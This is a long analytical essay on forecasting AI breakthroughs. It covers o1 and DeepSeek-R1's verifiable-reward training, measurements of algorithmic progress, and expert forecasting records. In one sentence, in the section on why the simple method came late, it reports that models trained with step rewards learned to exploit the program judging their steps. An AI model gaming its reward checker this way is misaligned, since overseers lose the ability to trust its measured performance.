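OpenAI announced its o1 model on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. The main test was the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school mathematicians. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can check it and guessing rarely works. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems, and o1 solved 74%. The score rose smoothly with more training and with more computation per question.

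ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on visual puzzles, described o1 as "let's think step by step" applied in training as well as in use. *o1* (2024), a profile of the model, quotes a release-day post in which OpenAI's Noam Brown asked what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. People proved it with AI in November 2026, 26 months after a score of 74% on a school exam made news.

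OpenAI published o1's scores but not the method behind them, and it hid the model's raw chains of thought from users, partly for "competitive advantage". Outsiders had several guesses. OpenAI might have sampled many answers and trained on the good ones, as Zelikman did, or rewarded each step, as Lightman's results suggested. It might have searched through a tree of possible continuations, as AlphaGo does with Go moves, or trained the model on examples of corrected mistakes.

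### How the reward works

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with a large model that they had trained only to predict text. For each question, it wrote 16 answers. A simple program then checked every one, either by comparing the result with the known answer or by running the model's code on test cases. A correct answer earned a reward, and so did putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The team then scored each answer against the others in its group:

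A = (reward − group's average reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward for correctness, so the model learns nothing about how to solve that question.

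R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, and wrote about 16 answers to each question, or about 5.3 million in total. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although nobody had shown it any worked examples at this stage. Its answers grew longer, it went back over its work more often, and it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. To fix this, the team added a few thousand readable examples and more rounds of training to make the final R1, which scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for the latest version of o1.

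The blogger morluto notes that Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its Kimi k1.5 on the same day, 20 January. The model scored 77.5%. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) also describes rewarding final answers without using step rewards, tree search or a value function. A value function is a program that estimates after each step how likely the model is to succeed. It would penalise a wrong turn, even though recovering from one is useful practice for the model.

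*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name for this kind of training, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", two months before DeepSeek published. The model gets a reward only if a check confirms that its answer is correct.

### Parallel discovery or copying

| Date | Step | Known link to earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Players make GPT-3 work step by step | none |
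| Late 2021 | Scratchpads | none to the players |
| January 2022 | Chain-of-thought prompting | shares an author, Maarten Bosma, with the scratchpad paper |
| March 2022 | STaR | starts from worked reasoning in prompts |
| May 2023 | Step-by-step verification | builds on written steps |
| September 2024 | o1 | Lightman worked on it |
| November 2024 | Tülu 3; first DeepSeek and Moonshot reasoning models | came after o1 |
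| January 2025 | R1 and Kimi k1.5 | came after o1 |

The players' discovery is the most likely to have been independent, if only because nobody is known to have made it earlier. It is unclear whether the scratchpad team had heard of it.

Many people were looking for something like o1. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls the combination of language models with AlphaGo-style learning a "holy grail" for many leading laboratories. In August 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind and Berkeley reported that extra computation per question could let a small model beat one 14 times larger on problems where the small one already had some success. Specialists in computer-checked proofs recognised the approach at once. Seven minutes after Floris van Doorn started the thread *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024), Jason Rute replied that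 o1 resembled what already worked in their field.

DeepSeek had also started before o1. In February 2024 it published the rule for scoring each answer against its group, along with an earlier mathematics model. It released a preview of R1 that November, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. That was about ten weeks after o1, which would have been very little time to start from nothing. Before k1.5, Moonshot released a mathematics model in November and a visual one in December, according to the investment site Longport.

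But all of these teams finished after seeing o1. The Kimi Team cites OpenAI for the approach. The first version of DeepSeek's paper credits o1 as the first model to improve by lengthening its chain of thought, and Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, titled its analysis *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*. Lambert and colleagues write that they too used "partial details from proprietary methods". So the release of R1 and k1.5 on the same day is much weaker evidence that an idea was within many researchers' reach than the two papers on variational autoencoders, whose writers didn't know of each other's work. The blogger Johnny Lee reports that a Hong Kong team reached R1's main finding within days of DeepSeek, and that team may have worked independently of DeepSeek, though not of OpenAI.

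A more direct way to copy a model is to train on its answers. A model trained on only tens of thousands of solutions distilled from o1 beat o1-preview, an earlier and weaker version, on the AIME. Guo and colleagues say that they did not deliberately include such material when training their base model, but that the web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether text from o1 was necessary, they applied their method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released in August 2024, before o1. It reached 22.3% on the AIME, well above the 7.9% scored by the standard version of the same model but far below 78%. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face says he can't be completely sure about R1, but thinks other laboratories' replications show that the recipe probably works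 without OpenAI's answers.

### What it is worth to know that something is possible

OpenAI's rivals had less to work from than Thomas Hancock, who had a piece of Goodyear's rubber to study. They had a product whose reasoning they couldn't see, a page of test scores and two graphs, but the announcement still helped them a great deal.

Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that rewarding final answers can produce a large gain. If it can, each three-month attempt has a 30% chance of success, so the first attempt has a 3% chance overall. After three failures, the laboratory should put the chance that the method works at about 4%. A fourth attempt would have only about a 1% chance of success, so a sensible manager would have stopped by then. A laboratory that knows the method works can fail three times and still give the fourth attempt a 30% chance.

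DeepSeek had failures of this kind. Guo and colleagues report that models with 7 and 16 billion weights consistently failed to improve on the AIME, and that step rewards and tree search did not work well enough in training either. They don't say how many of these failures came before September 2024, so it is hard to tell how much o1 encouraged them to continue.

The public dates suggest that the hazard rate rose sharply. In the 30 months between STaR and o1, one company demonstrated the method. In the next two and a half months, at least three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba) released reasoning models. If successes had kept arriving at an average of one every 30 months, the chance of three or more in two and a half months would have been about one in 10,000. Some of the rise would probably have happened anyway, because the models that companies could start from were improving.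 But we can't infer from the four months between o1 and R1 how long everyone else would have taken if OpenAI had failed or kept quiet.

### Predictions made before o1

Several people described the insight, or something close to it, in advance, but gave no date. Zelikman and colleagues correctly suggested in *STaR* that their loop could become the basis of more sophisticated methods in many fields. In July 2023 Noam Brown, who had just joined OpenAI, pointed out that AlphaGo owed much of its strength to the minute or so it could spend on each move. He thought a general version of this might be worth having even if it made a language model a thousand times slower. He was also right, but he was describing work he planned to do himself.

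The press reports were more leaks about work in progress than forecasts. Rumours of an OpenAI breakthrough had begun by 22 November 2023, when Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff saw great promise in a project called Q*, which could so far solve only grade-school mathematics problems. AI Archive's *The New Paradigm (Test Time Compute)* dates the rumours to March 2024. The Reuters report was right that something important was coming and that it involved mathematics, but it did not explain the method or say when it would be ready, and o1 appeared almost ten months later.

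Two days after the Reuters report, Nathan Lambert (later lead author of the Tülu 3 paper) guessed that Q* combined tree search over reasoning steps with rewards for individual steps. He was right that reasoning steps and rewards mattered. R1 was later trained without tree search or step rewards, so neither was necessary, though OpenAI has not published enough to show whether o1 used them. In July 2024, two months before o1 was released, Reuters came closer by reporting that an OpenAI project called Strawberry resembled STaR, but it could not establish how close the project was to release.

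### Why the method did not work sooner

One explanation is that earlier base models, the models developers start from, were too weak. If a model solves a question with probability p, the chance that at least one of its 16 answers is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^16

At p = 15.6%, the base model's average on the AIME, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 93%. At 1% it is 15%, and at 0.1% it is less than 2%, so the model would almost never get a correct answer to learn from. GPT-2 failed in Zelikman's loop for much the same reason. Size alone doesn't determine the result, since Qwen2-Math-7B succeeded and was as small as one of the models that failed at DeepSeek. Its makers had trained it heavily on mathematics, so it probably started with more correct answers.

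Weak base models can't explain the whole delay. PaLM already solved 57% of grade-school problems in the spring of 2022, which was more than enough to start training on, and later that year a DeepMind team tried rewarding final answers on the same set of problems. The gains were useful but much smaller than o1's. The Kimi Team says that earlier published attempts had not produced competitive results, and that longer text was key to its own success. On contest problems from 2024, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). GPT-3 could handle only 2,048 at a time, including the question. R1-Zero's score also jumped late in training, when DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

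OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and in 2023 offered a version that could handle 32,768 tokens. A company with models like that could perhaps have made the method work a year or so before o1. Most others had no suitable base model until 2024. Weak models and short outputs therefore seem to explain most of the wait, though the last year may have passed because researchers neglected the simple method.

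That neglect is understandable, because the more elaborate methods had already had famous successes. Lightman's 78% came from step rewards, and AlphaGo used tree search. When Guo and colleagues tried step rewards, they found it hard to define a single step of reasoning or judge whether it was right, and models learned to exploit the program that judged the steps. Tree search struggled because a sentence can continue in far more ways than a chess game can. They add that their failures don't prove these methods can't work.

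The simple method could also look disappointing to people who tried it. In the largest Tülu 3 model, which Lambert and colleagues added after their first release, training with verifiable rewards raised the score on a standard set of competition mathematics problems from 59.9% to 67.3%. An earlier stage of training had lowered the score from 63.4%, so the net gain was about four points. A team that got this result in 2023, before o1 showed how much further the method could go, might reasonably have moved on.

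## Measurements: does AI progress come in large steps or small ones?

Forecasters who can't predict when any single insight will arrive may still be able to predict the total progress from many of them. This depends on lumpiness, the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones.

Suppose researchers in one field make 100 small advances in an average decade, each worth 3 units of progress, and researchers in another make 3 large ones, each worth 100. Both fields average 300 units per decade. If the advances arrive independently and at random, their number follows the Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. The typical error in a forecast of 300 units is then √100 × 3 = 30 units in the first field and √3 × 100 ≈ 173 in the second.

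| | 100 small advances | 3 large advances |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 300 | 300 |
| Standard deviation | 30 | 173 |
| Chance that the total is within a fifth of the average | 96% | 22% |
| Chance that the total is less than half the average | almost none | 20% |

The second field also has a 5% chance of no advances in the whole decade. The typical error in the first column is low only because the small advances are independent. If they all rely on the same funding, and this makes the average itself uncertain by 30%, the typical error rises from 30 units to about 95.

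### Measuring ideas in compute

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If a new method matches an old one with a tenth of the compute, it has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. The paper also quotes a 2013 review by Katja Grace, who looked at chess, Go and several other areas of computing and found that improvements tended to form "a relatively smooth curve on the scale of years". Grace warned that her examples probably overstated the typical pace of progress, since people notice problems where progress is fast.

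The best-known estimate for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They began with a scaling law for a model with N weights and D words of training text:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

where A, B, α and β are constants. They then multiplied N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the calendar year, so that a model from 2020 counts as larger than a model of the same size from 2015. The growth rate that best fitted 231 models was their measure of algorithmic progress. The compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

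Extrapolating this rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a gain of about 22,000-fold, although Ho and colleagues never directly observed a gain that large. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, and they concluded that this improved performance more than new algorithms did. Compute rose along with the calendar year, so their effects are hard to separate. Whitfill later argued that correcting for this might cut the estimated gain by a factor of ten.

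This method can't show whether progress came in steps, because the formula assumes that it was smooth. Ho and colleagues also tried letting the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year. When they chose 2017, the year of the transformer, progress was much faster afterwards. The rate changed little when they chose other years, and they didn't regard the 2017 result as strong evidence of a speed-up. In a separate calculation, they estimated the transformer's gain at a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. Gains multiply, so researchers compare them by their logarithms, and on that scale 7.2 is about a fifth of 22,000.

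### Taking the ideas out again

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain through ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one component of a system and measure how much worse it gets. The team took a small modern transformer and put back older versions of its parts, such as the methods for normalising its numbers and marking the position of each word. They measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

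Most of the tested changes saved less than a third of the compute, and few saved as much as half. Together, all the tested changes, including the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separately measured gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for better data and other untested improvements brought the total to about 76, which is nearly 300 times too small.

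They found much of the missing progress by training larger models. To reach a fairly easy target, an LSTM (the standard recurrent network before 2017) needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. For a harder target, it needed 29 times as much. They extended the fitted curves to 2023 computing budgets and estimated that replacing LSTMs with early transformers gave a 352-fold gain. Hoffmann's correction to the balance between model size and training text added a factor of 3.7, and all the other changes together added a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total, and the transformer and Hoffmann's correction together account for 88%.

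On these figures, progress came mostly in large steps, yet it looked smooth to outside observers. Gundlach and colleagues explain how this can happen, using a series of transformers that share the same design but are trained with about four times as much compute each year. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against a slightly simpler transformer. An exponential curve is therefore poor evidence that researchers are having new ideas at a steady rate, since one idea from 2017, the transformer, and a growing supply of chips can produce it.

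A forecaster can extrapolate such a curve for as long as compute keeps growing, but the date of the next large advance is harder to predict. Two large advances in the 11 years from 2012 to 2023 average one every five and a half years, which would give a 60% chance of at least one in any five-year period. But two events are very little evidence about a rate, and a 90% confidence interval for the rate puts that chance anywhere from 15% to 94%.

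The 88% is less certain than it looks. The fitted curves start at 10^16 operations, and the 2023 budget is about a million times larger. The two changes still made up most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the curves' slopes by 25% either way, but they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have done well enough to change the result. They did not test new datasets, and they stopped at 2023, so they left out reinforcement learning. The second change also partly corrected a mistake, so it would have gained less if developers had never followed Kaplan's advice to build such large models.

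The size of the steps also depends on what counts as one advance. The transformer's gain was large, but its parts had appeared separately over several years, so progress would have looked more gradual to someone following the parts than to someone following the performance of finished systems.

Work from 2026 builds on the finding that some gains appear only at large scale. Economists have often modelled capability as algorithmic quality multiplied by training compute, which implies that a better algorithm helps equally at any scale. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects this and considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, a sudden leap in ideas would raise capability only as far as existing compute allowed, and the rest of the gain would come only with more chips.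 Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also thinks algorithmic progress might be much slower if training compute stopped growing, though he considers this unsettled.

Scale also makes large advances harder to recognise early. An idea that saves 99% of the compute at large scale may save very little in a small test, and Gundlach and colleagues allow that some ideas could make small models worse and large ones better. A laboratory could therefore reasonably discard such an idea after a small trial.

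### Citations as a measure of size

The economist Robin Hanson has argued from citation data that progress in AI depends no more on a few large advances than progress in other fields does. In any field, a few papers receive a large share of the citations and most receive hardly any, and the distribution in AI looks much like those elsewhere. If citations roughly track how much a paper contributed, then advances in AI vary in size about as much as those in other sciences. Someone who expects one insight to transform AI would need a reason to think AI is different.

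The usual reply is that citations count how often other researchers mention a paper, not how much it improves capability, and researchers constantly cite convenient tools. The paper on Adam, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training, is among the most cited in AI, but in Gundlach's experiments the choice of such a method made less than a twofold difference. OpenAI, on the other hand, never published the method behind o1, so there is no paper to cite.

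Even if citations were a good measure, Hanson's comparison would show only that AI progress is about as uneven as progress in other fields, which may be quite uneven. Gundlach's experiments measure something much closer to capability, but they cover only one field, so they can't show whether AI is unusual. Ho and colleagues report that a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms found that many had stagnated while others improved enormously, which somewhat supports Hanson's view that unevenness is normal.

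### Jumps in other technologies

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. It measured each jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. By 2020 it had examined 37 trends and found ten events that were each clearly equal to more than a century of earlier progress, including the first nuclear weapons. The group chose some of the trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so ten in 37 probably overstates how common jumps are.

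AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals, so the same improvement can be a historic jump or a few fairly normal years, depending on how fast the technology was improving before. *Historic trends in light intensity* reports that the brightest light people could make grew more intense by roughly 0.4% a year between 424 BC and 1943. Manhattan Project scientists then made a brighter flash to photograph explosions, by setting off explosives surrounded by argon gas. AI Impacts counts this as about 1,000 years of progress in one step, which at 0.4% a year is about a 50-fold increase in intensity. After 1943 the average rate was about 190% a year, at which a 50-fold increase takes less than four years.

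The laser, first operated in 1960, made light in an entirely new way, but it produced no jump in maximum light intensity equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Instead it made progress faster, and maximum intensity doubled about every four months for the next fifteen years. The absence of a jump depends partly on how AI Impacts defines a trend. It starts a new trend once two results in a row are far above the old one, as the arc lamp of 1936 and the argon flash were, so it compared the first laser with a much faster trend that began with the arc lamp. Still, the laser shows that a deep insight can make a curve steeper without producing much of a step.

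Neither invention was easy to predict. Charles Townes, one of the laser's inventors, thought that people understood the necessary physics by 1930. Few of the scientists involved cared about peak intensity for its own sake, so AI Impacts suggests that jumps may be more likely in things nobody is trying to improve. If so, scores on the tests on which AI companies compete should improve fairly smoothly, and jumps are more likely in abilities that few people measure. But one case from optics is weak evidence for this.

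### Known insights in the AI record

AlexNet was a visible step. Winning entries in the ImageNet contest misclassified 28.2% of the pictures in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut that to 15.3% in 2012. At the earlier pace, that drop would have taken more than four years, although two contests are weak evidence of a trend.

The longest general record for recent models is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into a single scale. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023. Among models without reasoning training, the best score rose by about 6 points a year. Epoch AI finds that the best score among all models has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first o1 models. It reached 162 in June 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

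The initial step was modest. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, six days after Google released the best model of the older kind, which scored 135.2. The difference is about 15 months of progress at the old rate. A ten-year jump would have required a 60-point lead and a score of 195, well above any model released by November 2026. The change in slope had a much larger effect because it added another 8 points every year.

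Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the bend is real by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checking how well each curve predicts the later part. The four records are the index, a set of mathematics tests, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, and the time horizon from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

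On three of the four measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with a one-off jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not been training them for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

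Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a good candidate explanation for the acceleration, because the three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. But companies also began to use more compute on each answer in the same few months, and the effects of the two changes can't be separated from the curves alone. The timing is also imprecise. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024 for the index, five months before o1, and to October 2024 for METR's time horizon.

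Progress may have sped up at different times for different companies. In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in a long-running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that the speedup of 2024 was really a speedup in OpenAI's scores. Anthropic's models kept improving at their old rate until late 2025 and then sped up by about the same factor of two. nostalgebraist suspects that the same insight caused both speedups. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) instead attributes most of Anthropic's speedup to AI's own help with research. If nostalgebraist is right, an industry-wide curve can hide a delay of more than a year between the first company to benefit from an idea and the next.

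Even people who knew about the insight found its effect on the curve hard to predict. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably good arguments that much more reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress, perhaps a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. Companies did greatly scale up reinforcement learning, but there were no very large jumps. The time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024.

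The newest models may also depart from the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Adding 14 points a year to Fable 5's score gives about 168, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead of the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable's score is only one data point, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 alone ran from 159 to 166. The six-point gap above the trend could be the start of faster progress, or the next few models could return to the trend. The first o1 scores were equally ambiguous in the autumn of 2024.

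METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks to the time-horizon tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. METR's staff considered none of the new AI tests that the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee. Most of the long records track answers that a computer can check, so an insight that mainly improved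 judgement might hardly show up in them at first.

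## Forecasting records: experts, base rates and language models

We can test whether people can predict insights by checking their past predictions. The best-known examples are failed predictions by experts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, collected some in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that important technologies often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the people building them.

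Yudkowsky's first example is Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, online material for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives Wright's figure as a thousand years. In a 1908 speech, Wright recalled saying fifty years, and the thousand-year figure appears in a later biography. He made the remark after a disappointing summer of glider tests, so it was probably more of a complaint than a forecast.

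The other example is the physicist Enrico Fermi. In 1939 he gave a 10% chance that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split others. According to the historian Richard Rhodes, Fermi's colleague Isidor Rabi told him that ten per cent was not a remote possibility if they might die of it. Fermi oversaw the first chain reaction in December 1942. His estimate could still have been reasonable, since about one in ten things given a 10% chance should happen.

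Writers on AI also like the story of Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on radioactivity, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". By Rhodes's account, Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction the next day while crossing a road in London. Rutherford looks wrong within 24 hours, but only if we go by when someone first stated the idea. Szilard did not know which element would work, nobody found that uranium atoms split until the end of 1938, and Fermi did not demonstrate a chain reaction until nine years after Szilard's idea. When Szilard warned the American government in 1939, he too had no way of knowing that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years.

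Someone could also pick stories in which advances came later than predicted. In a MetaFilter discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one reader objected that AI had been ten years away for longer than they had been alive. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39 years.

A bigger problem is that Yudkowsky's stories are about technologies that arrived. Suppose experts say that 200 technologies are decades away, and ten of them arrive within five years. All ten will make good stories, although the experts were right about the other 190. Yudkowsky is still right that a technology can be close when it seems far off. But a planner needs to know how often this happens, which requires recording forecasts before the results are known.

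### Surveys and tournaments

AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, a period that included the transformer, scaling laws and GPT-3, then thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

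OpenAI released ChatGPT between the last two surveys. It worked much like models that OpenAI had already described in print, so the researchers seem to have changed their minds more because of a convincing product than because of a new idea. Their answers also depended heavily on the wording. In 2023, the date was 2047 when AI Impacts asked about automating every task and 2116 when it asked about automating every occupation, even though a machine that does every task better than people should also be able to do their jobs.

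Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, also moved their dates earlier. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* reports that in 2021 they expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049, a year later in 2037, and a year after that in 2033. Forecasters who have already accounted for everything they know should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier. Several large moves in one direction therefore suggest that they were too slow to respond to the evidence, although a couple of real surprises could produce the same pattern.

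Forecasts about test scores are easier to check because the results are known within a few years. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on four tests for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best model at the time scored 7%. The forecasters expected 13%, and the actual score was 50%. They were close on recognising actions in videos (73% predicted, 75% achieved) and slightly too optimistic about how well image-recognition programs would resist deliberate attempts to fool them (70% predicted, 67% achieved).

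The MATH score came from Minerva, a Google model that was trained on a large amount of extra mathematics and wrote out its steps before answering. Wei and colleagues published their paper on that kind of prompting in January 2022, five months after the forecasts. Four questions are a very small sample, but the forecasters made their largest error on the one where a recent insight made a large difference.

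Forecasters also thought AI was unlikely to win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest mathematics contest for school students. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave it a 2.3% chance, and AI specialists gave it about 9%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025, using reasoning methods that nobody had convincingly demonstrated when the forecasters answered.

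### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published a forecast of when people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. She made several guesses, which she called biological anchors, at how much computation it would take to train one. One guess was based on the computation in a human brain, and another on the computation in all the animal brains in evolutionary history. She took a weighted average of these guesses and estimated when developers could afford that much computation. Her central estimate was in the 2050s.

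Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, checked her assumptions in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The calculation depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by how efficiently the best algorithms use it. If effective compute has to grow by twelve powers of ten, which is about the distance Alexander mentions, and it multiplies by g each year, then

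years needed = 12 / log₁₀(g)

Cotra's assumptions, and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update of her model, implied that g was about 3.6, which makes the wait from 2020 about 22 years. Epoch AI's measurements put g at 10.7, which cuts the wait to about 12 years. The full models are more complicated, but the effect is similar. The central date in Davidson's update moved from 2043 to 2030 when John Crox used Epoch AI's numbers.

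Most of the error came from Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI's figure was 200%. She had predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well. Changing only the efficiency figure in the calculation above moves the date from 2042 to 2033.

Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet result, which implies algorithmic progress of about 70% a year. She lowered that figure because she expected slower progress on broader tasks. Alexander thinks she should have raised it, since later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. nostalgebraist noticed at the time that the estimate rested on a single paper about image recognition.

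Nobody yet knows whether 2030 is right. Alexander can compare Cotra's inputs with what happened between 2020 and 2025, but his only support for the new date is that it matches current opinion. Cotra's mistake is still useful evidence about insights, because the gains from many ideas did add up to a roughly steady trend, as she had hoped, but she got the rate badly wrong. She gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those people now typically forecast.

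Yudkowsky had a different objection to Cotra's method. He expected a fundamentally different way of building AI to make her calculation irrelevant. Alexander finds that this hasn't happened. He counts only two changes in the trend, one around 2010 in the size of training runs and one around 2024, when reasoning models appeared. He thinks the second was probably too small to matter over twelve powers of ten. But the annual rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled around then, so someone who cared about test scores could reasonably call it a large change.

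### Learning from experience

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work. He argued that models' failure to learn this way was the main obstacle to replacing office workers with AI. A human assistant gets better over six months of corrections, but a model's weights normally stay fixed once a company releases it.

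Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, agreed about the problem and told Patel that October that fixing it and other weaknesses would take about a decade. In December Patel said that companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, but that matching people at it would take another five to ten years.

Epoch AI then built a test of this ability around an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model normally plays the opening part of the game ten times and can keep notes. Only the better of the last two playthroughs counts, so the model can use the first eight to experiment. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, and a player can complete up to 21 objectives.

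Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results on 1 July. The models' scores stayed roughly flat even over 30 playthroughs. The main danger in the game is fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and someone playing at random loses 3.5, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1. The models also kept building similar decks, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. An experienced player's advice gained them only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more. Bogaart and colleagues called the ability to learn from repeated attempts one of the biggest open questions in AI.

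Epoch AI also began to measure learning directly, by comparing a model's score after practice with its score when it had only two playthroughs and both counted. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three. Benjamin Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Their developers released all three between 28 October and 18 November, less than five months after the July results.

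The comparison with people is approximate. Epoch AI had results from 13 people, recruited through its researchers' contacts. It measured their learning as improvement over their first two games, which they knew would not count. If they took those games less seriously than later ones, they would seem to have learned more than they did, although Epoch AI saw no sign of this in the records.

A high score can also come from one clever discovery. According to Epoch AI's page on Ou's work, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The best human player had found the same trick, but earlier models had used the card without discovering it. Epoch AI has since banned the card to measure broader learning.

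Patel and Karpathy were right about what was missing. A year after Patel's essay, the best models still got no better at a board game with practice. Patel's expectation of visible progress in 2026 also looks right. The game doesn't settle his date of 2032, because a game with fixed rules and 21 countable objectives is much simpler than a job. But nothing in the July scores suggested that models would come close to human learning on this test by November.

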